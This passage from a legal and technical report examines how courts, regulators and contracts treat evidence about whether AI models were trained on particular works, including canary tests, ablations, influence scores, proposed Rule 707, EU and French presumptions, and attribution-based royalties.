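| Likely ruling | Admit | Admit, if the draw is documented | Admit, with a dispute over scale | Exclude as proof of cause |

**The corpus search** is the easiest to admit. The expert can properly conclude from it that the article, or a text sharing a stated amount of wording with it, is in this dataset. She can measure how often the search fails by searching for the original text of 500 articles that the crawl records show the developer kept. If she finds all 500, she can say with 95% confidence that the search misses fewer than 0.6% of such articles, since $0.994^{500} \approx 0.05$.

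Cross-examination would concentrate on the data she received, because she may have searched perfectly but been given the wrong files. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright hearing in California at which the plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, over a 17-year period, in its training data. The judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

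The hearsay rules favour the claimant. A publisher suing a developer can use the developer's own records against it, because an opponent's statements don't count as hearsay. A developer that wants to use its own manifest to prove that an article was absent normally has to rely on the exception for business records, which the publisher can defeat by showing that the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. A manifest that an engineer compiled after the lawsuit began would be clearly open to that challenge.

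**The canary test** supports only the narrow claim that the developer trained on the planted string. Its great advantage under *Daubert* is that the site sets the limit on the false positive rate before anyone runs the test. If the developer did not train on the string, the chance that it would rank first of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. An expert can easily misstate a first-place result as a 99.9% chance that the developer did train on it.

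To judge how strongly the result suggests that the model trained on the canary, the court needs a likelihood ratio, the kind of figure DNA experts report. If a canary of this kind ranks first in 30% of models that trained on it and 0.1% of models that did not, the ratio is $0.30/0.001 = 300$. A juror who first thought there was a 10% chance that the model trained on the canary should raise that to about 97%, while one who started at 0.1% should raise it only to about 23%. The opposing lawyer would ask where the 30% came from, since published tests used models far smaller than a commercial chatbot. The lawyer would also ask how many canaries the site had planted and whether the expert was reporting all of them.

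An ordinary membership test would be harder to defend in court than a canary, because nobody can state its error rate for a particular work. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such methods test whether a model "behaves as if it has seen a dataset", and that different datasets can make models behave alike. A lawyer could therefore argue that a positive result does not prove the model was trained on the work.

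An ablation is a controlled experiment, which judges know how to evaluate. The expert can testify that removing a specific group of works from a particular model's training data changed a specific result by a measured amount, with a margin of error from repeated runs. She would face questions about how many runs she made, what she put in place of the missing data, and who chose the group. A developer's expert who removed one book, as in *Kadrey v. Meta*, should expect to be asked what happened when the company removed all the books.

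The bigger dispute would be over scale. A publisher's expert can afford to retrain a model with a billion weights, but the lawsuit concerns one that may be hundreds of times larger, and the developer could cite *Joiner* to argue that the gap between the expert's data and her conclusion is too great. She could partly answer this by running the experiment at three or four model sizes. If the effect held steady or grew with size, applying the result to the commercial model would be much easier to defend than if she had tested only one small model. If the effect shrank, the experiment would weaken the publisher's case.

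**The influence-function score** is the weakest evidence under *Daubert*, at least when the expert offers it to prove that the dolphin article caused an answer from a large commercial model. Peer review helps her a little, but almost every other factor counts against her because the error rate is unknown and she chose the settings herself.

A lawyer could also draw much of the cross-examination from the attribution literature, since federal rules allow reading from a reliable publication while questioning an expert. Li and colleagues define their task as ranking documents that "likely support" an answer, and leave the causal question about training to influence methods. To test for methods that merely detect resemblance, they also built decoy articles that keep the subject, name and much of the wording of a real source but lack the fact in question. OLMoTrace's developers and Anthropic's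 influence researchers have published cautions too, so an expert who claims more than her tool's developers do will need to justify it.

A judge might still admit the score for a narrower purpose, such as explaining why the expert picked certain articles for an ablation, with the ablation itself used to prove the effect. The ruling could also be different for a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, because it would be practical for the expert to check MAGIC's scores by retraining the model in dispute.

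### Scores without an expert

Rule 702 governs witnesses. A publisher's office manager might upload a model's answer to an attribution website, print the ranked list and bring it to court. She would offer no opinion of her own, so it isn't clear that the rule would apply to the list.

Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. Its original wording, included in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 29 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), would hold "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to the same requirements as an expert's opinion. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comment period closed in February 2026.

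The response was mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considered the rule redundant. In the committee's *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness said he had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert.

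In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but declined to advance it. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. An influence score is a prediction of what retraining would do, so it arguably qualifies, though a phrase search probably doesn't.

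The draft's explanatory note is more useful to an attribution expert than the rule itself. Furman sets out a list of things for judges to consider, among them:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access, for instance through research licences

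The note adds that a judge should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how it reaches them, unless an expert explains how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Under that test, a court could admit results from a trained program like the one in DataDignity, which matches answers to documents, even if nobody could say why it ranked one article above another. The program would need to do far better than finding a correct source in its top ten about half the time.

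Rule 707 remains a draft in December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. New federal rules normally start on 1 December, which suggests the end of 2029 at the earliest. The committee met again on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, for which the committee is drafting a separate rule. An undated Law360 article, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

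### Experts in England and Germany

English civil courts control expert evidence mainly through procedural rules rather than exclusion. A party needs the judge's permission to call an expert, which the judge grants only for evidence that is reasonably required. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the party paying them. The expert's report must say who carried out each test and, where specialists disagree, summarise the range of opinion. The judge can order the two sides' experts to meet and write down what they disagree about, or appoint a single expert for both sides.

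Because of the duty to summarise the range of opinion, an expert who ranked articles by gradients would have to tell the court that methods from other families produce almost unrelated rankings. An American expert might mention this only under cross-examination. The judge, who normally sits without a jury in such cases, would then be more likely to give the score little weight than to exclude it.

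English patent judges also generally require a party that relies on an experiment made for the lawsuit to disclose the preliminary experiments that led up to it. This practice would suit attribution well, because an expert would have to disclose the rankings she computed before choosing the one she presented.

In Germany, the court chooses the expert, but if the parties agree on someone, it has to appoint that person. The court tells the expert what to investigate and can question her about her report. The parties may object to her for bias, much as they could to a judge. A report that one side commissions counts as part of that side's argument, but the court can't ignore it when it contradicts the appointed expert on a serious point.

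Having the court appoint the expert removes most of the incentive to shop for a method, but it makes the result depend more on one person's choice. If the expert prefers gradients to comparisons of meaning, that preference may determine which articles look influential, and the judge may never see the alternative unless a party pays for it. A neutral expert could be hard to find, since many of the people who can run these methods on large models work for AI developers or receive funding from them. The party with the burden of proof usually pays the expert's costs in advance, and a single ablation on a mid-sized model could cost more than everything else in the case.

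### Rulings on experts in AI copyright cases

The closest thing to a test of attribution testimony is a San Francisco lawsuit by authors against Databricks and MosaicML over Books3, a collection of pirated books. The authors' expert used a language model to help decide whether the companies' model had memorised their work. In the summer the defendants asked the court to exclude him, arguing that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its answers doesn't make anyone an expert (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026).

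Mealey's *Authors: Expert's LLM-As-Judge Methodology Easily Surpasses Admissibility Bar* (2026) covers what is evidently the same dispute. It reports that the authors replied in August that their expert easily passes the "low bar" for admissibility and that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him. No ruling on him has surfaced so far. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) says that Judge Charles Breyer will hear the summary judgment motions by video on 18 December.

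"Low bar" is an odd way to describe Rule 702 after the 2023 amendment, but the defendants' position also seems too broad. Experts often rely on software, and researchers routinely use one language model to grade another. They check the grader by comparing its grades with those people give. The expert could do that with a few hundred pairs of texts. He could also give the grader outputs from a model known not to have trained on the books, and count how often it wrongly reported memorisation. If he did neither, the judge would have no error rate to consider.

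The evidence also has a problem of fit, because the authors say their expert found memorisation of their "styles and works", and copyright doesn't protect a style. Even a consistent grader would be measuring the wrong thing if it couldn't distinguish a good pastiche of a novelist from a copied page.

Other disputes over experts in these cases have revealed little about attribution methods. In the New York litigation, Judge Stein struck out a supplementary report by the plaintiff authors' expert, Michael Lasinski, in October 2026 and barred the plaintiffs from relying on a paper about AI-generated books flooding the market. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had already given up the paper and didn't oppose the motion. OpenAI and Microsoft had alleged that the plaintiffs' lawyers funded the paper, which the plaintiffs and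 the paper's authors denied under oath. The one-paragraph order doesn't address the allegation or the quality of the research. In Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion to Exclude the Testimony* (2026), the writers and artists suing Google in California asked the court to exclude two witnesses, William Patry and Ryan Sullivan.

In May 2025, a judge in a suit brought by music publishers struck part of a statement by one of Anthropic's data scientists. She had cited a real article on statistics, but Claude had formatted the reference and got the title and authors wrong. The error damaged her credibility, although it did not involve her arithmetic.

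Lawyers have also cited research papers without calling the researchers who wrote them as witnesses. Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the first extraction studies, wrote *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) as a guide for these lawyers because both sides kept misusing his results. In it, he objects to a court filing that said his team had generated 175 million images and found only 109 copies. The team had tested 350,000 training images, with 500 attempts at each, and Carlini says the 109 copies should be compared with the 350,000 images tested. That changes the rate from about one in 1.6 million to about one in 3,200.

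Carlini looks for private data in the worst case and his papers report minimums, so even the higher rate does not estimate how much a model memorises. His first study found about 600 memorised passages in GPT-2. Some people cite that figure as the total, but the team had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand.

Carlini thinks the judges have read his work more carefully than the lawyers have. In a suit over GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, the court was unpersuaded by a study that wasn't only about Copilot and didn't test the plaintiffs' own code. In a case brought by artists, another judge refused to let the website DeviantArt use the low count of copied images in one sample to get the claims dismissed, because the artists disputed what the sample showed. Both decisions came at an early stage, before any expert had to satisfy Rule 702, but the first suggests how a court might treat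 an attribution study of a different model. Carlini advises lawyers to collect evidence about their own case.

None of these disputes depended on an influence-function score. The closest evidence to such a score was Meta's single-book ablation, and the authors in that case challenged its relevance more than its method.

### What a regulator can act on

A regulator can start from much less, because its first step is usually a question. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for documents without first proving a violation. If $p$ is the chance that a lead is right, $b$ the benefit of catching a real problem and $c$ the cost of a wasted request, then asking is worthwhile when

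$$p\,b > c.$$

If a request costs all parties a total of €50,000 and catching a problem is worth €5 million, a lead needs only a 1% chance of being right to justify the request. An influence ranking could easily meet that threshold even if a court would never admit it under *Daubert*. A national authority that checks high-risk systems can also follow the lead into the training data, whereas a court often has to decide on whatever evidence the parties managed to collect.

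Tests that need the model's weights may be more useful to such an authority than to a claimant. Gobeajă and colleagues study models that sort texts into categories, such as emotions. They measure how strongly each keyword is associated with each category inside the model, then compare the pattern with that of a model trained only on the suspect dataset. On average, their method beat the membership tests they compared it with, and it worked best when the datasets differed clearly in subject and vocabulary. An inspector could use it to decide which of a vendor's undeclared sources to ask about, and a wrong guess would waste little of the inspector's time.

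American agencies have more freedom with evidence than courts do, even in formal decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act allows them to receive "any oral or documentary evidence", though the final order needs reliable and substantial support. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a disability benefits case, the Supreme Court held that an agency could rely on an expert who had refused to share the private surveys behind her figures. A judge applying Rule 702 might well have excluded her testimony. If the FTC sues a developer in federal court, the ordinary rules of evidence apply.

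When evidence is weak, private auditors can give "limited assurance" under the international standard for their work, which means stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. An auditor could honestly write that about a hiring model after an influence analysis and a few small ablations, provided she described what she had done. Her statement would not justify telling a rejected applicant that the training data had played no part in the rejection.

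More serious consequences require stronger evidence. If the Commission fines a provider, the EU's courts can review the fine in full and cancel or change it. An influence score may be a good reason for the Commission's first letter to a provider, but before setting a fine the Commission will want the records, the data, or an experiment whose result the provider can't plausibly explain in another way.

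## What the law does when influence cannot be proved

A claimant who can't get the records or pay for the experiment needed to prove influence may still win. Courts can sometimes order a developer to disclose evidence, presume a fact until the developer disproves it, or count the loss of data against whoever lost it. Companies can also agree in advance to divide money according to an attribution tool's scores, and then nobody has to prove that the scores are right.

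### Presumptions for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but an AI system counts as newly marketed if an update changes it substantially.

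The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover copyright claims or lost job offers. The man whom a chatbot called a fraudster could claim under it only if the statement had made him ill, and he would also have to show that the chatbot was unsafe.

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 10 offers five shortcuts:

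| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

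The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. According to the directive's preamble, reproduced on the legal site Lexaris, this includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could therefore ask a developer to list every document about children's medicines in its training data. An order to retrain the model without those documents would be harder to justify, because retraining would produce new evidence.

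The rule in the last row of the table was written with AI in mind. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty. She then needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, whereas national law might otherwise require a high degree of probability.

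To argue that proof is excessively difficult, a claimant could cite Brando on how immature attribution methods are. If the methods improve, developers will be able to argue that proof is no longer excessively difficult, which could make some claims harder to win.

### Bad advice from a health app

Suppose in 2027 a mother asks a health app how much medicine to give her child. The app recommends ten times the correct dose, and the child ends up in hospital. Her lawyer finds out that the developer had fine-tuned the app's model on posts from a forum full of misplaced decimal points.

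The lawyer's best approach is probably to ignore the forum and argue that the app is defective because it recommends dangerous doses, using the saved answer as evidence. He would not need to show which posts the model had learned from. A court might well call the dangerous recommendation an obvious malfunction, and an overdose is the typical result of such a defect.

The case is harder if the app instead advised her to wait a day before seeing a doctor, and doctors disagree about whether that advice was reasonable. The lawyer might argue that the forum posts made the app treat symptoms as less urgent than it should. He would ask for the posts and any tests the developer had run on them. If the developer refused a disclosure order, the court would presume that the app was defective, but not that the defect had harmed the child.

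If the developer complied and the evidence was still unclear, the lawyer could rely on the last row of the table. Posts giving the same advice, together with evidence that the app says "wait" more often than rival apps, might make his theory likely enough. A breach of the AI Act's data governance rules could also lead a court to presume a defect, but those rules don't apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028.

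Could the developer use attribution to rebut the presumption? It has the data and the weights, and fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat. Say it trains 20 models with the forum posts and 20 without, and collects 500 answers from each. The models trained with the posts wrongly advise waiting in 2% of their answers, and the others in 1.8%. By the same reasoning as in the gossip site example, the chance that the posts were responsible is

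$$\frac{0.020 - 0.018}{0.020} = 10\%.$$

Allowing for sampling error raises this to at most about 30%, if the models in each group behave alike. That is good evidence against the theory about the forum. Low influence scores for the individual posts would be much weaker evidence, because the posts may overlap, as the three dolphin articles do.

But the models trained without the posts also gave the bad advice. The mother's lawyer could stop relying on the forum and argue that the advice itself is the defect, and the developer's experiment would then support her case. Since the directive doesn't require fault, her claim wouldn't depend on where the advice came from. Attribution can rebut a claim about particular data, but a developer facing the broader claim needs other evidence, such as expert opinion that the advice was reasonable or that earlier treatment wouldn't have helped the child.

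A developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence might not cover traits that pass through unrelated data, such as the love of owls. Even if the developer couldn't have found the cause in the data, it might have found the bad advice by asking the app enough questions.

Attribution may be more useful when companies argue over who should pay. A firm that substantially modifies a product and sells it counts as a manufacturer, but it isn't liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its changes didn't affect. A firm that fine-tuned another company's model could test the original model with the same questions. If the original gave the same bad advice just as often, the firm would have a decent defence. The supplier could reply that fine-tuning changes weights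 throughout a model, so no part of it was unaffected.

### Presuming that a work was used

The Product Liability Directive doesn't help authors, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have proposed three presumptions for copyright cases. All three concern the use or copying of a work, and none presumes that the work influenced a particular answer.

| | European Parliament | French Senate | US TRAIN Act |
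|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider hasn't fully met its transparency duties | A clue makes use of the work plausible | The developer fails to comply with a subpoena for training records |
| What the court presumes | Protected works were used in training or in producing answers | The disputed work was used | The developer copied the work |
| Rebuttal | Proof that the work wasn't used | Proof that the work wasn't used | Proof that the developer didn't copy it |
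| Status in December 2026 | Non-binding resolution | Passed by the Senate, awaiting a vote in the National Assembly | Bill before Congress |

In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament asks the European Commission to propose the first of these. The resolution's transparency duties would require providers to list every copyright-protected item they used, which goes far beyond the AI Act's public summary. A provider that lost a case would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*).

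This rule is attractive because a developer could avoid the presumption by publishing good records, and a complete list would also settle most questions about whether a given work was in the training data. But the resolution notes that copyright arises without registration. Almost every blog post and holiday photo may be protected, so a developer would have to list most of the web pages it used. If one missing item meant that the developer hadn't "fully complied", it would face the presumption for every other work.

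The European Commission has not committed itself to a presumption. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promises to investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement and to explore whether they need further help obtaining information.

### The French bill

France has come closer to passing a law that would presume an AI provider had used a protected work. Under the single article of the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a civil court would presume this if a clue from the system's development, deployment or output made it plausible. The rule would also apply to cases already before the courts.

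The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, reviewed the original bill in March. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) lists possible clues, including a model's answers, technical reports, scientific articles and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. A single clue can be enough to trigger the presumption, so a membership test that is too weak to prove use might still trigger it, as might documents from the OpenAI litigation in New York.

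The Conseil d'État stresses that the bill presumes use, not infringement. A provider could still argue that the exception for text and data mining allowed the use. It could also rebut the presumption with its own records or ask for a court-appointed expert, who would examine the data under rules that protect trade secrets. A company that only built an app on somebody else's model could bring the model's provider into the case.

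Like Company could probably trigger such a presumption with Gemini's summary of the dolphin story. Google might then prove from its records that it never trained on the article. But the bill refers only to "use", which could include retrieving the article from the web to answer the question, so Google might need its retrieval logs as well.

Supporters of the presumption say that only the developer knows what it used. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, Maurel (2026) also argues that the presumption would encourage licensing, which is almost non-existent in France outside the press. The government started talks between the two industries in June 2025, but they failed. The bill's sponsors hope it will push both sides to reach agreements, according to a Sénat summary.

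In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues against a presumption of use in France. He expects many opportunistic lawsuits, because works in the same genre nearly always resemble one another. He also asks why France needs a presumption when a claimant can already request a court-appointed expert. His main objection is that a provider can't prove that it didn't use a particular work "among billions of parameters".

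That objection confuses the model with its training data, which the developer can search if it kept a copy. Rudoni's point is stronger where the data is gone, or where the only match is a passage quoted on another site. A small company with poor records could lose on this question even if it had never used the work. His point about resemblance is also fair. A model can imitate a genre without having seen any particular book, so judges would have to insist on better evidence than resemblance.

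Some deputies tried to narrow the bill. In *Amendement n°AC15*, Thevenot (2026) proposed requiring several serious clues that point the same way. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have exempted providers that meet the EU's transparency duties. This exemption would have weakened the bill considerably, because a provider can meet those duties with a summary that doesn't mention the disputed work.

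Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reported in November that the trade body Afnum and the French AI company Mistral were still fighting the bill. According to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA* (2026), digital companies also warned that some models might leave France, but did not name any.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April, and the National Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged in June. Burnod (2026) reports in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). So the presumption isn't law yet, and the final version may differ from the Senate's.

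### A subpoena before the lawsuit

American authors can face a problem even earlier, because a complaint in a US federal court must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. The plaintiff usually has to get past this stage before she can demand the other side's records. In late August 2025, a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' claim of direct infringement. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders* (Morgante, 2025) presents the ruling as an example of how hard it is to prove use when the dataset is secret. An author in that position needs evidence she can get from outside the company, such as a long passage extracted from the model or a document that names the dataset.

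The TRAIN Act (Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act) would let a copyright owner request records before she can prove that a developer trained on her work. She would have to swear that she believed in good faith that it had. A court clerk could then issue a subpoena for copies of the training material, or for records that identify her works with certainty. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied her works. Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2024 and again in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

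The subpoena would produce much better evidence than a membership test, and an author who learned that her book wasn't in the data could drop the matter without suing. But she needs only a sincere belief that her book was used, so developers could face thousands of requests, each requiring a search for other copies and editions of the work. The bill penalizes people who use it in bad faith, but the penalties wouldn't stop an author who was sincere and wrong. It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that had already deleted the records.

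German courts already use a milder rule. If a claimant can't know what happened inside a company, and the company can reasonably be expected to explain it, the company has to give a specific account rather than a bare denial. Otherwise, the court treats the allegation as admitted. If the company does give such an account, the claimant still has to prove her case.

### When the data is gone

An adverse inference is a conclusion a court draws against a party that has destroyed or withheld evidence. The classic English case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were the finest that would fit, unless the goldsmith produced them.

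American federal courts are more cautious about electronic data. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party lost data it should have kept for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The jury may assume that the lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

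A developer can defend itself by showing that it deleted the data before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, that it had an innocent reason for deleting it, or that another copy exists. OpenAI deleted its Library Genesis datasets before anyone sued, so the authors suing it would have to show that it already expected a lawsuit and intended to keep the evidence from them.

A jury could infer that a lost dataset contained the claimant's novel, but would still not know how much the novel had changed the model. A court that followed *Armory* closely might assume the largest influence consistent with the known facts, but no court appears to have done so with training data.

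### Royalties by agreed score

The music industry has started to use attribution scores to divide money. In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, launched a licence that allows AI companies to train on its members' works. Licensees pay a fee and a share of their revenue, and must use outside attribution software, which the start-up Sureel supplied for the first licence. Musical AI offers a similar service to music distributors and AI developers.

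Sony's researchers have published a method that could serve the same purpose. They adjust a copy of a music model to "unlearn" one generated song, then measure how much worse the copy has become at predicting each training track. The tracks whose predictions worsen most get the most credit. This reverses a normal ablation, but it may work because, in the influence function formula, the effect of a training track on a song equals the effect of the song on the track. The method needs one adjustment and one pass through the catalogue for each song, which takes far less compute than retraining without each track in turn.

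Suppose a contract divides a fixed pool of money $R$ in proportion to each track's score $a_i$:

$$P_i = R\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

If the tool overpays one songwriter by €1,000, the others together lose €1,000. The AI company pays $R$ either way, so it has little financial reason to care whether the scores are accurate. The songwriters bear the losses from errors, so they need the right to audit the tool more than the company does.

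They can accept a much less accurate tool than a court could, because random errors partly cancel out over many songs. Suppose a songwriter deserves 1% of the money on average, and the tool's figure for a single song is typically wrong by 5 percentage points. Usually it gives her nothing, and occasionally it gives her 20%. That would be useless as evidence about one song. Over 10,000 songs, if the errors are independent and average zero, the typical error in her share falls to

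$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.05 \text{ percentage points}.$$

She would receive roughly 0.95% to 1.05% of the pool. A contract also only has to improve on the alternatives. If the songwriters would otherwise split the money equally, an attribution tool is better once its errors are smaller than the real differences between their contributions.

If a tool consistently overrates famous or unusual songs, the errors won't cancel out over many payments, and members who discover this can change their music to exploit it. The payment rule can add further errors. Wang and colleagues study a scheme that pays only the highest-ranked items, because small contributions are harder to measure reliably. A songwriter whose work helped a little with every generated song might never rank high enough to be paid.

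The contract can also make a wrong score binding. Under English law, when parties agree that an expert's figure will be final, courts generally enforce it even if the expert made a mistake, as long as the expert followed the contract's instructions. If the contract specifies version 3 of a certain tool, a songwriter can object that the company ran version 2, but she usually can't object that version 3 scored her song incorrectly unless the contract lets her challenge obvious errors.

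A score binds only the parties who agreed to it. A songwriter who never joined the scheme can still sue over unlicensed training, but she couldn't rely on others' acceptance of the tool to prove her case. Members can protect themselves against errors in the scores by dividing part of the money without using them. If the scheme pays out half the pool in equal shares, an error costs members half as much, but a songwriter whose work contributed more than the others' also loses part of what she earned.
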